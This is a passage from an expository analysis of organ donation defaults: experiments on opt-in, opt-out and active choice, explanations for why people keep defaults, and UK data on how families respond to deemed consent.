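American states had acted on the hypothetical results long before Kessler and Roth published such an experiment. They could not adopt opt-out, because US law requires an affirmative statement before anyone joins a donor register, but they could copy the condition with no default, which had done nearly as well as opt-out. Kessler and Roth obtained the driving licence forms of 50 US jurisdictions, 41 of which used a yes/no question. Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, said his state changed its form only because Steve Jobs lobbied for it.

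Kessler and Roth built software that connected to the Massachusetts donor registry, so that participants could change their actual status during the study. All participants had to have a Massachusetts driving licence, learner's permit or state identity card. Between 2010 and 2016, 514 people took part in a laboratory at Harvard, and another 529 did so online in 2016. The laboratory participants, who received $15, did not know beforehand that the study concerned organ donation. About 46% of them were already registered, close to the state average. The online participants learned the topic early enough to drop out easily, and 81% of those who stayed were registered donors, which suggests that many people who disliked the subject had left.

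The software randomly assigned people to one of two questions. Under opt-in, an unregistered person could tick a box to join the registry, or leave it blank and continue. Under the yes/no form, which is active choice in the strict sense, the person had to choose between joining and staying off the registry before continuing.

Among the 377 people who arrived unregistered, the yes/no form did not increase registration. Estimated registration was 2 to 4 points lower than with opt-in, depending on the statistical controls, and neither estimate was close to significance (p = 0.64 and 0.42). The yes/no form did 8.5 points worse in the first round of the study and slightly better in the other two.

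Kessler and Roth calculate that the smallest effect they could reliably detect was about 14 points among the unregistered and about 7 points across all 1,043 participants. Their null result is informative because both figures are well below Johnson and Goldstein's 37 points. Smaller benefits remain possible, since the confidence intervals around the two estimates include gains of up to about 5 and 7 points.

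The table compares these results with the earlier ones. The Massachusetts row covers all the laboratory participants, including those who were already donors, because Johnson and Goldstein's participants were also a mix of donors and non-donors.

| Experiment | What a yes did | Opt-in | Opt-out | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Goldstein, 161 people | Nothing | 42% | 82% | 79% |
| Moseley and Stoker, 4,005 unregistered people | Opened the register's website | 15% | 23% | 20% |
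| Moseley and Stoker, the same people | Completed registration | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Kessler and Roth, 514 people in the laboratory | Set actual donor status | 60% | Not tested | 60% |

The 60% figure comes from a young and highly educated group, about half of them students, so it does not describe Massachusetts as a whole. But these people's answers had real consequences, and a smaller share of them ended up as donors than said yes in the imaginary state (79%) or approve of donation in surveys (nine in ten Americans).

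Two checks by Kessler and Roth suggest that people ticking boxes without reading hardly raised the opt-in figure. For participants who were already donors, ticking the box meant leaving the registry, and 4 of 311 ticked it. Later participants were shown a box to tick if they were 100 years old, and 2 of 308 did.

A more serious limitation is that everyone in the study could already have registered when they got their licence or card. People easily swayed by a yes/no question may have joined then, leaving a group less affected by the wording. The experiment alone can't rule this out.

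### Three states that changed their forms

Kessler and Roth also collected registration rates from state licensing offices, which ask both first-time applicants and people renewing. California switched from opt-in to yes/no in July 2011 and New York did the same in October 2013, while Hawaii switched from yes/no to opt-in in September 2014. For each state, they compared the change in registration with the change over the same period in 39 states that had not changed their question.

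With controls for lasting differences between states and for national trends, registration in California fell by 1.9 percentage points relative to the other states. In New York it rose by 0.1 points, and in Hawaii, which had abandoned the yes/no form, it fell by 1.7. Only the Californian result was statistically significant. If the yes/no form discouraged people, registration should have risen when Hawaii dropped it. Combining the three states, Kessler and Roth estimate the effect of a yes/no question at −0.1 points, with a margin of error of a little over two points either way.

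In these comparisons, registration in New York and Hawaii may already have been drifting away from the other states before the forms changed, and the statistical significance of the results depends on how the analysis adjusts for that. The new forms also weren't pure active choice, because New Yorkers could answer yes or "skip this question", and Californians could leave the question blank, although staff were then supposed to ask them to complete it. Still, an effect anywhere near 37 points would have been hard to miss. The small effects in the states also make it less likely that the Massachusetts result was due only to the kind of people who had remained unregistered.

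Together, the laboratory and state results remove the main evidence that active choice recruits many more donors than opt-in. They also undermine the 79% as an estimate of how many people would agree if they had to decide. A yes/no question can still be useful because it records refusals, which a blank box does not, and those records may affect what relatives later decide.

The results cast doubt on the claim that the form of the question greatly changes what people choose when they are paying attention to it. They do not show that opt-out would fail to raise registration. Kessler and Roth never tested opt-out, and on a real register it is bound to raise the number of people who count as donors. The 82% under opt-out comes from the same small hypothetical experiment as the 79%, so there is some reason to doubt it too, but no one can infer its true value from a test of a different question.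 Moseley and Stoker proposed measuring it directly by randomly giving driving licence applicants forms with an opt-in, opt-out or yes/no question, and using the form to set their actual donor status.

### Asking the same people again

Asking people again made a large difference in Massachusetts, though the form of the question made little. Of the 377 unregistered participants, 102 (27%) joined the registry and the rest stayed off it. Of the 666 who were already donors, 6 (under 1%) left. All the unregistered participants had passed up at least one earlier chance to join, so for about a quarter of them, staying off the registry had not been a settled refusal.

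Information may also have affected registration. In the first round, Kessler and Roth showed some participants a list of the organs that a donor can give. Among people who weren't already registered, the registration rate was about 12 percentage points higher with the list than without it. The evidence is fairly weak (they report p < 0.10, a looser standard than the usual 0.05) and comes from only 213 people. Those who saw the list also tended to give higher estimates of how many lives one donor could save. If the effect is real, it differs from a default effect because the list gave people a reason to donate. Someone who registers for that reason is closer to endorsing donation than someone who leaves the default unchanged.

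Some of the 102 may simply have wanted to please the experimenters. Participants could reasonably guess that researchers studying organ donation wanted them to register, even though the instructions were fairly neutral and donors could leave as easily as others could join. Kessler and Roth reply that people may feel similar pressure at a licensing office, and that the rate of joining was almost identical in the laboratory (27.0%) and online (27.3%), where no experimenter was present. The similar online rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the online group had probably lost many of the people least willing to donate. This pressure matters much less when comparing the two forms, since both groups would have felt it. The best check on the 27% would be to count how many of the new donors were still registered years later, but Kessler and Roth note that most licensing offices have kept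 only a person's current status.

Under opt-in, registered donors could stay registered by doing nothing. The yes/no form made them choose between remaining and leaving, and all but two of the 355 who saw it chose to remain. Kessler and Roth conclude that a listing on an American registry probably reflects what the person currently wants. That conclusion depends on the person having said yes to being listed, so it does not extend to people registered by default under an opt-out law, such as the Dutch adults who later replaced "no objection" with a refusal.

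## Experiments on why people stay with the default

We can partly infer what a person registered by default wants from why he did nothing. He may have meant to object and never got round to it, or he may have taken the law as advice from people who know more. Psychologists usually give three reasons why defaults work: keeping the default is easy, it looks like the recommended option, and people judge the alternatives against it. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (2025), a study of donation policies, still lists these three. Other researchers have argued that the default changes what donating means, that it suggests what most people do, and that many people have no preference until someone asks them.

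### Effort, delay and thoughts of death

Registering a decision takes some work. Johnson and Goldstein mention filling out a form and finding a postage stamp, and add that many people find the decision itself unpleasant and stressful. If this is why people do nothing, they can have a clear wish without having registered it, as may be true of the 17% of Germans who favoured donation but had not recorded it. An online form may also have stopped most of the people who visited the register's website in Moseley and Stoker's experiment.

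Johnson and Goldstein compare organ donation with saving for retirement. When one American firm raised the default contribution for new employees from nothing to 3% of income, the share who saved anything rose from 31% to 86%. Johnson and Goldstein doubt that effort explains such results, because the sums at stake are too large to give up just to avoid a form. But someone who keeps putting off the form until next week can lose a lot of money without ever deciding to.

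Fewer employees chose to save more than 3% after the change, which is harder to interpret. The effort of filling in the form could explain it, because an employee who wanted to save 5% had less to gain from doing so once the firm was already setting aside 3%. Employees might equally have assumed that the firm considered 3% a sensible amount.

Effort can't be the whole explanation, as the one-click donor experiment suggested. Johnson and Goldstein also describe a case from car insurance. New Jersey gave drivers a limited right to sue for pain and suffering unless they chose a more expensive policy, while Pennsylvania gave them the full right unless they chose a cheaper one. Only 21% of New Jersey drivers ended up with the full right, compared with 70% in Pennsylvania. In an experiment with the two policies, 53% of people chose the full right when it was the default and 23% when it was not.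 This 30-point gap appeared even though there was no real paperwork, which may be why it was smaller than the gap between the states.

If people stay with the default because registering a choice takes effort or they put it off, they already have a preference, and a shorter form or a reminder should help them record it. But someone who is reluctant to think about death, and puts the leaflet away as soon as they see what it is about, has never compared donating with not donating and may not have formed a preference.

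### The default as advice

*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on what people infer from a policymaker's choice of default in organ donation and retirement saving. When participants took the policymaker's role, those who favoured donation were more likely to make it the default. Other participants, told only which default policymakers had chosen, thought the policymakers were more in favour of donation when the default was to be a donor. This inference was reasonable, since people who set defaults often do have a view about what others should do.

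Someone who keeps the default because he takes it as a recommendation is deferring to the policymaker. He might keep the opposite default just as readily, without being lazy or confused, because he wants to follow the advice of better-informed people. But his choice then depends on whether he trusts them and has understood them correctly. A government might keep opt-in because it thinks the state should not presume consent, while hoping that everyone will sign up. A citizen who took the rule as advice against donating would have misread it.

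Distrust can reverse the default effect. Someone might opt out because he resents being presumed to consent. Steffel and colleagues give a possible example from the Netherlands, where many registered donors changed their status to non-donor when the country adopted presumed consent.

The experiments by McKenzie and colleagues are better evidence that people infer a recommendation from the default than that they follow it when deciding about their own organs. Everett, Caviola and colleagues (2015), in *Doing good by doing nothing?*, tested both steps, but with small sums of money instead of organs. In one study, participants could keep a bonus or give it to charity, and then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they thought the researchers wanted people to give. The average was 5.18 when giving was the default and 4.54 when it was not, so participants did infer a recommendation. But this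 belief did not help predict who gave once the analysis included what participants thought about other people. Everett and colleagues caution that a recommendation from a government may carry more weight than one from researchers running an online task.

### Losses and the order of thoughts

A default also gives people a starting point. Psychologists have found that people tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Johnson and Goldstein apply this to donation, where respondents often mention the satisfaction of helping others but also the thought of a body that is no longer intact. By registering, a non-donor would gain the satisfaction and lose the comfort of an intact body, while a donor who withdrew would do the reverse.

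Loss aversion can keep a person at the default under both rules. Let *s* be the value she places on the satisfaction of being a donor, *b* the value she places on an intact body, and λ > 1 the weight she gives to losses relative to gains. Under opt-in, she registers only if *s* is greater than λ*b*. Under opt-out, she objects only if *b* is greater than λ*s*. If λ is 2, she keeps whichever default she is given as long as *s* is between half of *b* and twice *b*. Her values are the same under both rules, and the calculation leaves out the effort of filling in a form.

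Some people may care more about keeping what they have even after thinking it over, so the extra weight she puts on losses isn't necessarily a mistake, and *s* being greater than *b* doesn't necessarily mean that her real wish is to donate. Whether *s* is greater than *b* is also difficult to observe, because people already have a status even when they are asked a question without a default. The unregistered participants in Kessler and Roth's Massachusetts experiment were non-donors before they saw either form. The yes/no question removed the pre-set answer but left their starting point unchanged, so its failure to raise registration doesn't count strongly against loss aversion as an explanation.

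In *Partitioning default effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) proposed that people consider the default first, and that the reasons for keeping it then make it harder to think of reasons for the alternative. In their experiments, people chose between incandescent and energy-saving light bulbs. The default influenced which considerations came to mind, and changing the order in which participants considered the two options could weaken the default's effect.

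This is more encouraging for anyone who wants to learn what people think, because it suggests a remedy. A survey could ask half its respondents to start with reasons for donating and the other half with reasons against, then give everyone time to consider both. If the two groups then gave similar answers, the order of their thoughts would no longer explain the remaining gap. But choosing light bulbs is very different from deciding about organ donation, where the first thought may be so unpleasant that people stop thinking about it.

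Inertia can also keep people with an option that most newcomers reject. Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues (2012) mention in *The default pull* that people stay with their retirement plan provider when new options become available, though most people choosing for the first time prefer the new ones. Loss aversion or ordinary delay could explain this. In both cases, the number of people who have stayed with a plan is a poor guide to how many would choose it now.

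### Whether donating means the same thing under both rules

Davidai, Gilovich and Ross (2012), in *The meaning of default options for potential organ donors*, proposed a more radical explanation, that the default changes what the choice to donate means to people. In their first study, Americans rated agreeing to donate as a more substantial act under opt-in than under opt-out, and rated not agreeing as a greater failure of responsibility under opt-out. The second study found the same pattern in Germany and Austria.

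In the third study, American participants rated acts requiring different amounts of effort and sacrifice, and Davidai and colleagues used the ratings to place the acts on a scale. On this scale, donating organs in an opt-in country was close to leaving half of one's wealth to charity, while donating them in an opt-out country fell between letting others go ahead in a queue and volunteering some time to help the poor.

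If people see their own decisions this way, a German who has never registered and an Austrian who has never objected could have the same values. The German has declined to make what seems like an exceptional sacrifice, while the Austrian has gone along with what seems like an ordinary courtesy. Easier forms would not make their choices more alike, because donating would still mean something different to each of them. For the same reason, it would not make sense to ask which of them had shown the true preference for donation.

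Some people seem to distinguish between opting in and not opting out. In *If I donate my organs it's a gift* (2019), a qualitative study of what people planned to do under an opt-out law, those who intended to opt in saw deemed consent as ambiguous. One 20-year-old woman said that "providing no objection is not actually consenting to donating". She would be a donor whether she registered or not, but she wanted it to be clearly her choice. People who opt in are likely to care more about this difference than people who don't, so her view may not be typical.

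Davidai and colleagues' ratings have another possible explanation. Participants mostly judged other people's decisions, and an observer learns more about a donor who had to act than about one who did nothing. Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025), in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, group the organ donation results with other cases in which people infer a weaker preference when someone accepts a default than when someone rejects one. They argue that this inference is rational. Accepting a default is weaker evidence of a preference, since the person may like the option or may only be following a recommendation.

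Liu and colleagues showed 120 American adults stories about schoolchildren who could have broccoli or chocolate as a snack. A star marked the snack that the parents had picked as a good choice. Participants rated each child's preference from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more). Ratings for children who took broccoli averaged 2.05 when the parents had picked broccoli and 1.43 when they had picked chocolate. For children who took chocolate, the parents' choice made almost no difference (3.87 and 3.84). Obedience is a plausible reason for eating broccoli, but almost everyone would assume that a child who eats chocolate likes it, whichever snack the parents picked.

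The chocolate ratings were so close to the top of the scale that they had little room to differ, so Liu and colleagues repeated the study with another 120 people and a scale from −100 to 100. They found the same pattern. But the star was closer to a recommendation than to a true default, because every child still had to pick a snack. Liu and colleagues expected the result to hold for defaults that apply when people do nothing, but were still testing this.

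A donor in an opt-in country may therefore seem more committed simply because observers can tell that she meant to donate, even if donating means the same to her as it would under an opt-out rule. The 2012 studies still show that observers interpret donation differently under the two rules, but they are weaker evidence that the people choosing understand the choice differently. Asking new donors and non-donors under each rule what they thought they were agreeing to or refusing would provide better evidence.

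### What people think others do

A default can also suggest what is normal. Everett and colleagues distinguish between beliefs about what most people do and beliefs about what most people approve of. In their first study, 177 Americans who had completed a short online task could keep a $0.50 bonus or give it to an anti-poverty charity. Everyone had to answer the question. When giving was the default, 35% gave, compared with 20% when keeping the money was. Participants guessed, on average, that 50% of others would give when giving was the default and 38% when it wasn't. They also thought that others approved more strongly of giving when it was the default. Once Everett and colleagues took both beliefs into account, the default had no detectable effect of its own.

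Later studies gave less consistent results. With Greenpeace as the charity, 23% gave when giving was the default and 11% when it was not, but beliefs about others did not explain the difference. In the third study, which used a pre-ticked box, beliefs about what others do, but not about what they approve of, explained part of the effect.

In the third study, 81% of people reportedly gave when giving was the default and 19% when it was not. These percentages don't fit the study's own statistics. With 141 people in two groups of similar size, they would produce a chi-square value (a measure of how far two groups differ) of about 54, but the published value is 19.44. Since the percentages add up to 100, they may be each group's share of everyone who gave. The giving rates would then be about 43% and 10%, which is still a large difference but about half the reported one.

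Participants answered the questions about other people after making their own decision, so the decision could have shaped their beliefs about others instead of the other way round. Someone who has just given money may assume that others would do the same.

The fourth study avoids this problem. Everett and colleagues told 136 people about a fictional voluntary charity tax in Sweden. Some read that the tax was opt-out, and others that it was opt-in. All of them then divided a real $1 bonus between themselves and a charity. Those who had read about the opt-out tax gave $0.43 on average, and the others gave $0.29. Effort and loss aversion cannot easily explain this difference, because the bonus choice had no default. Everett and colleagues think that participants had picked up a norm of giving, but they did not measure perceived norms in this study. The opt-out story might just have made charity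 seem more ordinary.

Participants who read about the opt-out tax were no more supportive of introducing it at home (4.26 out of 7, against 4.40), although the default apparently affected how much they gave. If organ donation works similarly, a person might go along with being a donor because it seems to be what people do, and still be lukewarm about presumed consent.

A norm of this kind could also sustain itself on a donor register. Under an opt-out law, nearly everyone counts as a donor, and people who learn this may take it as a sign that nearly everyone has agreed. If they then decide not to opt out, they are counted as donors too, which helps keep the number high.

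### When there was no preference before the question

All of these explanations could apply to people who already have some view about donation. Johnson and Goldstein suspect that many people have no view and construct a preference when they have to answer. They cite a medical experiment in which patients, graduate students and physicians chose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. Half of each group saw the expected outcomes as death rates, and the other half saw them as survival rates. The description influenced the choices of all three groups, so neither high stakes nor medical training guaranteed a fixed preference.

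The people in the experiment had relevant values, since presumably everyone wanted to live, but they lacked a ready answer that would stay the same when the wording changed. A person asked about organ donation may likewise care about helping strangers, about her family's feelings and about her body, without having weighed one against another. Johnson and Goldstein take the undecided Virginians as a sign that forming a preference is difficult, though some of them may have known what they wanted and considered it none of the state's business.

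The other causes have more influence when people construct their preferences as they choose, so this explanation mostly complements the others. A person who has no answer yet is more likely to look for advice or copy others, and her answer will depend more on which thoughts come first. Once she has formed a preference, it may last, as it apparently did for nearly all the registered donors in the Massachusetts experiment. Some of them may have first thought about donation at a licensing office counter, but that doesn't make their wish to remain donors any less real.

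It would be a mistake to say that someone who has never answered whether she wants to donate has a hidden wish that the default kept her from expressing. Her answer might depend on where she was asked, and she might say one thing at a licensing office and another at the bedside of a cousin waiting for a kidney.

### Telling the causes apart

People probably stay with a default for several reasons at once, and we cannot separate these reasons by counting registered donors. Experiments could do so by changing one thing at a time. A much simpler form should reduce the part of the effect that comes from effort, but not the part that comes from people taking the default as advice. Telling people that officials had picked the default by lot should reduce the effect of advice and leave the effect of effort unchanged. Liu and colleagues predict that observers would then treat accepting the default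 as better evidence of a preference, because a default picked at random is not a recommendation, but they have not tested this.

The evidence on organ donation is still patchy. McKenzie and colleagues and Davidai and colleagues asked about it directly, but their donation results mainly concern what people infer from a default or from someone else's decision. The experiments on the order of thoughts used light bulbs, and those on norms used small gifts to charity. A pooled analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects where the default seemed to convey a recommendation or to represent the status quo, so effort alone is unlikely to explain default effects in general. The analysis does not show how the causes combine when people make real decisions on a donor register about what happens after their death.

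Why people stay with the default determines what a change in it could reveal. Since the Dutch law changed in 2020, the register has listed people who stay silent as "no objection", whatever their reason. A man who always wanted to donate but never posted the form has the same wish as before, and the new law happens to match it. His neighbour may have stayed silent because she trusts the health ministry, and a scandal there could lead her to object even if she feels the same about donation. If the meaning of donating changes with the rule, a third person who stayed silent both before and after 2020 was responding to a different question each time, and no single wish explains both responses.

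## How families and hospitals read silence

When someone dies without recording a decision about organ donation, relatives and hospital staff must interpret that silence. Under a soft opt-out law, donation normally goes ahead only if the relatives agree. If relatives took silence as a yes, they would agree about as often as the relatives of people who signed up. In England they agree about half as often, though they may have reasons other than doubt about what the silence meant.

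### What staff ask relatives

In the United Kingdom, specialist nurses from NHS Blood and Transplant approach the family about donation. Other clinical staff are not supposed to mention it, according to the official evaluation of the English law, *Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England* (McLaughlin, Williams and colleagues, 2024). If the dead person had opted in, the nurse asks the relatives to support that decision. If an adult left no decision and the law deems consent, the nurse asks them to support the deemed consent in the same way, so formally the family no longer makes the decision.

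McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, explain that deemed consent covers the transplant of common organs and tissues, but not research, training or rare transplants such as a face or a hand. Those need explicit consent, usually from a relative. A widow may therefore hear that the law presumes her husband's consent to giving his kidneys, then find that researchers need her explicit consent to use them, which makes the presumption hard to believe. Most of the families in the evaluation still felt that they were making the decision, whatever the dead person had or hadn't recorded.

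Nurses have found the new role awkward too. In Wales, they were supposed to start asking about the dead person's "decision" rather than "wishes". *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation* found that many kept talking about wishes because the families did. One nurse who worked on both sides of the border when only Wales had opt-out told the researchers, "We don't act any differently when we step over the border". The new word probably didn't catch on because someone who never thought about donation may have had wishes that bear on it, but made no decision for the family to support.

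Spanish families are as involved as English ones, but McLaughlin and colleagues found that conversations with them are shorter and have a different aim. English staff try to establish the person's last known decision. Spanish staff also ask whether the person was generally willing to help others, a question relatives can often answer even if no one ever mentioned organs.

British hospitals do not act on silence alone, even when there is no family to object and the default is supposed to settle the matter. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on the Potential Donor Audit* (2025) lists 21 potential donors in 2024–25 who had not consented and whose relatives staff could not trace. The audit labels these as cases in which donation "cannot proceed". Donation could proceed in ten other cases where staff could not trace the family but the person had given explicit consent. Some of the 21 may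 have fallen outside the opt-out law, but the audit lists no case in which deemed consent was enough by itself.

### How often British families agree

NHS Blood and Transplant publishes family consent rates for patients aged 80 and under who died in intensive care units and emergency departments. Its 2024–25 figures for England cover 2,501 conversations with relatives of eligible donors.

| What the dead person had done | Conversations | Donation agreed |
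|---|---|---|
| Said yes, on the register or otherwise | 1,109 | 86.6% |
| Left no decision, consent deemed | 872 | 46.3% |
| Left no decision, outside the opt-out law | 264 | 38.3% |
| Said no | 256 | 0% |

The first two rows differ by 40 percentage points. More recent figures for the whole United Kingdom are slightly worse. In 2025–26, families refused in 602 of the 1,092 cases where consent was deemed, or 55% (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2026).

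The difference of eight families in a hundred between the second and third rows is not a reliable measure of the effect of deeming consent, because the third row includes children, whose parents are much less likely to agree to donation after the heart has stopped.

The overall rate, 58.6% in England and 58.8% in the United Kingdom, understates families' willingness because it includes conversations about people who had themselves refused, 316 of them in the United Kingdom. Without these, families agreed in 66% of cases. On the other hand, a family counts as agreeing if it allows even one organ or tissue to be donated, and McLaughlin and colleagues found that most relatives agreed to donate some and refused others.

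The refusals attributed to the dead also call for some caution. Nine in ten of the recorded yeses were on the register, but only 54 of the 316 noes were. Staff learned of most of the other noes from something the person had said or written elsewhere, and often they would have had only the relatives' word for it. A son who doesn't want the operation could say his mother had opposed it, or misremember a remark of hers as opposition. The audit can't detect this, so it may count some relatives' refusals as refusals by the dead.

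### Why the rate has fallen since 2020

Across the United Kingdom, family consent fell from 69.3% in 2020–21 to 58.8% in 2024–25, and to 57% the following year. The rate had been rising for years before England's opt-out law took effect in May 2020, so the law is an obvious possible cause of the fall.

McLaughlin and colleagues think it very unlikely that the law caused the decline. The pandemic disrupted intensive care, changed which patients hospitals considered as donors, and led the government to postpone its public information campaign indefinitely. This is a good explanation for the first year or two but a less convincing one for later years, since the rate was still falling five years after the law took effect.

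In Northern Ireland, which kept opt-in until June 2023, the rate fell from 78.9% in 2020–21 to 64.9% in 2022–23. In Wales, which has had an opt-out law since 2015, it fell from 69.1% in 2020–21 to 57.2% in 2024–25. The numbers are small (76 conversations in Northern Ireland and 94 in Wales in 2020–21), but the declines suggest that something other than a change in the default was pushing rates down.

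Families have also become less willing to agree to donation when their relative had registered as a donor. *If I donate my organs it's a gift* cites a figure of 92% agreement in these cases in 2017–18. By 2024–25 this had fallen to 86%. A different mix of patients could account for part of the change, but distrust of deemed consent alone would not explain why families overrule registered donors more often.

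The Welsh law has had the longest trial. Molina-Pérez cites a study that found a significant rise in family consent 33 months after the law took effect. But ten years on, Leah McLaughlin of Bangor University said that consent rates were "no better now than when the legislation was introduced", in Nation.Cymru's *Wales' landmark opt-out organ donation law has had little impact* (2025). She allowed that the pandemic may have played a role. Her colleague Jane Noyes said that many families had not fully understood what deemed consent was, and that some struggled with the thought of surgery and lost sight of the people the organs might save.

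This evidence makes it hard to argue that relatives have learned to treat deemed consent as the dead person's own decision. The default may still affect families, because consent in Wales might have fallen further under opt-in.

### Relatives' answers under each rule

If the default guided relatives, they should agree to donation more often in opt-out countries when they don't know what the person wanted. Molina-Pérez, Rodríguez-Arias and Delgado, in *Opt-out policies capacity to increase organ donors is limited*, collected figures that allow a rough comparison. They sorted potential donors by whether the person had consented, refused or left no known wish, and by whether the relatives were in favour, were against or had no known view. The table includes only cases in which the person left no known wish and the relatives were either in favour or against. The last column is calculated from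 the paper's percentages.

| Place and rule at the time | Relatives in favour, % of all potential donors | Relatives against, % of all potential donors | In favour, % of relatives who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, opt-in | 42 | 16 | 72 |
| Sweden, opt-out | 36 | 14 | 72 |
| United Kingdom, mostly opt-in | 32 | 18 | 64 |
| Wales, opt-out | 15 | 10 | 60 |
| Denmark (one hospital), opt-in | 32 | 51 | 39 |
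| Netherlands, opt-in | 16 | 43 | 27 |

German relatives under opt-in agreed exactly as often as Swedish relatives under opt-out, while agreement rates in the four opt-in samples ranged from 27% to 72%. The samples are not very alike. The German one, for example, includes only cases in which doctors had already established death, so it may miss families who refused earlier. But the default can't explain why Dutch relatives were so much more reluctant than German ones, since both groups were under opt-in.

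The Dutch figures come from 1,039 potential donors in 2018, two years before the country changed its law. Relatives refused in nearly three quarters of the cases where they had to answer without knowing the person's wish. The register did not yet have entries of "no objection", so the figures don't show how the Dutch treat such an entry.

In the British row, 64% of the relatives who answered agreed to donation after brain death in 2017–18. In 2024–25, relatives agreed in 57% of brain-death cases with deemed consent. The two groups don't match exactly, and people who still hadn't registered by 2024 may have been less keen on donation than those who hadn't registered by 2017. But there is no sign that relatives became more willing once the law counted silence as a yes.

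### A blank box and a ticked no

An experiment can separate how people interpret silence from what kind of person stays silent. Kessler and Roth ran one in January 2013 alongside their work on registration in Massachusetts. They showed 803 people, recruited online, a dead person's registration form and the answer he had given, and asked whether the next of kin should donate his organs. Some forms had a single box to tick for yes, and the others required a yes or a no. Each participant considered four cases, and the main results come from the first, which the other cases could not have influenced.

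If the person had registered, about 94% of respondents thought the family should donate, whichever form he had used. Only 38.1% thought so if he had left the opt-in box blank, and 26.7% if he had ticked "no". The 11-point difference between a blank box and a "no" is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014), but with about 200 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points.

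Participants did distinguish between silence and refusal, but their support for donation when the box was blank was far closer to the level for an explicit no than to the level for an explicit yes. More than a quarter thought the family should donate even after the person had plainly declined, so participants cannot all have been trying to follow his wishes. Some presumably thought that saving lives mattered more.

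Kessler and Roth count the result as a disadvantage of yes/no forms, because families who find a recorded refusal may donate less often. An anonymous referee pointed out that this could equally be an advantage, since the family would be more likely to do what the person wanted. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on whether the aim is to recover more organs or to follow the wishes of the dead.

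The experiment has two limits. Participants judged what strangers ought to do, and Kessler and Roth warn against relying on hypothetical answers about donation. It also tested silence only under opt-in, where a person who wanted to donate had a reason to tick the box. Under opt-out, that person had no need to act, so an observer might read the same silence more favourably. The snack experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that silence would still count for less than an active yes.

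### Do relatives simply distrust silence?

People in England who signed up differ from those who didn't, so a gap would appear even if every family knew exactly what its relative wanted. The 40-point gap therefore doesn't, by itself, measure how much families discount deemed consent.

The register figures show how large this effect could be. Of every 100 adults in England, roughly 50 have opted in, 5 have opted out and 45 have recorded nothing. Suppose that 70 of the 100 want to donate, including all 50 who opted in. Only 20 of the 45 silent adults would then want to donate, so relatives who knew and followed their wishes would agree in 44% of deemed-consent cases. The actual rate is 46%, but the close match depends on the choice of 70. McLaughlin and colleagues report that around 80% of the public support donation in principle and 56% are willing to become donors themselves. Replacing 70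 with 80 or 56 changes the result to 67% or 13%. People who die in intensive care are also not representative of all adults. The calculation can't establish what the silent adults wanted, but it shows that families could be refusing in half of these cases without misjudging anyone.

Silence may be poor evidence of consent even under an opt-out law. After years of sign-up campaigns, many willing people in England have already registered, so those who remain silent may be less likely to be willing. Relatives may also reasonably doubt that the dead person knew about the new rule, because the government never ran its planned campaign.

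A gap of much the same size also appears under opt-in. Kessler and Roth cite figures from New England for 2010 to 2012, when hospitals recovered organs from registered donors at rates 32 to 44 percentage points higher than from unregistered ones. No one's consent was deemed there, so English families were probably not responding mainly to the weakness of deemed consent.

NHS Blood and Transplant is responding to falling consent by asking a million more people to register, because almost 90% of families agree to donation when they know the person wanted it. Registering probably helps. In *If I donate my organs it's a gift*, people who planned to opt in hoped that registering would spare their families a terrible choice or stop relatives from interfering. But the new registrations are unlikely to raise consent by 40 points among those registrants' families, because someone who signs up only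 after a national appeal may come from a less enthusiastic family than someone who signed up at eighteen with little prompting.

### Reasons that have little to do with the dead person's wishes

How the person died makes a large difference to what relatives decide. When consent was deemed, British families agreed in 57% of cases after brain death but only 43% when donation would follow circulatory death. Patients in both groups had recorded no decision, and it is hard to see why that should be weaker evidence of consent in one group than in the other. But donation after circulatory death requires the family to wait for the patient's heart to stop, and the donation may then not go ahead. In 2024–25, 73% of these patients became donors once their families had agreed, compared with 93% after brain death. Even when the patient had opted in, families agreed less often in circulatory cases (82%)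 than in brain-death cases (94%).

The reasons relatives gave fit this. NHS Blood and Transplant recorded one main reason for each of the 1,198 cases in which the family did not support donation.

| Main reason | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had said they did not want to donate | 243 | 20% |
| The process would take too long | 187 | 16% |
| The family was not sure the patient would have agreed | 144 | 12% |
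| The patient had suffered enough | 108 | 9% |
| The family did not want surgery to the body | 107 | 9% |
| Religious or cultural beliefs | 85 | 7% |

Uncertainty about the person's wishes was the third most common main reason families gave for refusing. The audit does not break the reasons down by what the dead person had recorded, but even if all 144 uncertain families were in deemed-consent cases, they would make up only 28% of the 520 that refused in those cases, so at least 72% gave another main reason. Families gave these reasons to a nurse while in shock, and may have found it easier to say "the process would take too long" than "I don't know what she wanted". Uncertainty may also make a family less willing to put up with a long wait.

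In interviews for the English evaluation, relatives most often asked themselves whether the person would have wanted the surgery, and much less often whether the person would have wanted to save lives. Many of those who refused thought donation would further harm the dead person or themselves, and refusing ended a long and distressing situation. McLaughlin and colleagues describe families gradually replacing the dead person's decision with their own values, most often when consent was deemed. The researchers recruited families through the specialist nurses, so some relatives never had the chance to take part, but unlike earlier research, the study included people who had refused.

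Fear of regret could have a similar effect. A daughter may think her father would probably have agreed, but still refuse because she could never undo a yes if she later learned that he had dreaded the operation. Wrongly agreeing would seem worse to her than wrongly refusing, even though she does not take his silence as a no. More certainty about his wishes would ease this fear, but so might a shorter and less frightening procedure. The audit has no category that would show how common this fear is.

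Hospital practice also affects whether families agree to donation. Families agreed in 63% of conversations with a specialist nurse present and in 9% of those without one. Most of this difference can't confidently be attributed to the nurse, because some of the conversations without a nurse only confirmed a registered refusal, and in others the family had already declined. But relatives in the evaluation relied heavily on the nurses for guidance and reassurance, which probably changed some answers.

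Silence probably makes it easier for relatives to follow their own views, since there is less to contradict them. But families sometimes overrule people who had said yes to donation. In Britain, 175 families did so in 2024–25, and in most of those cases the person had recorded their decision on the register.

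## Whether opt-out laws raise the number of donors

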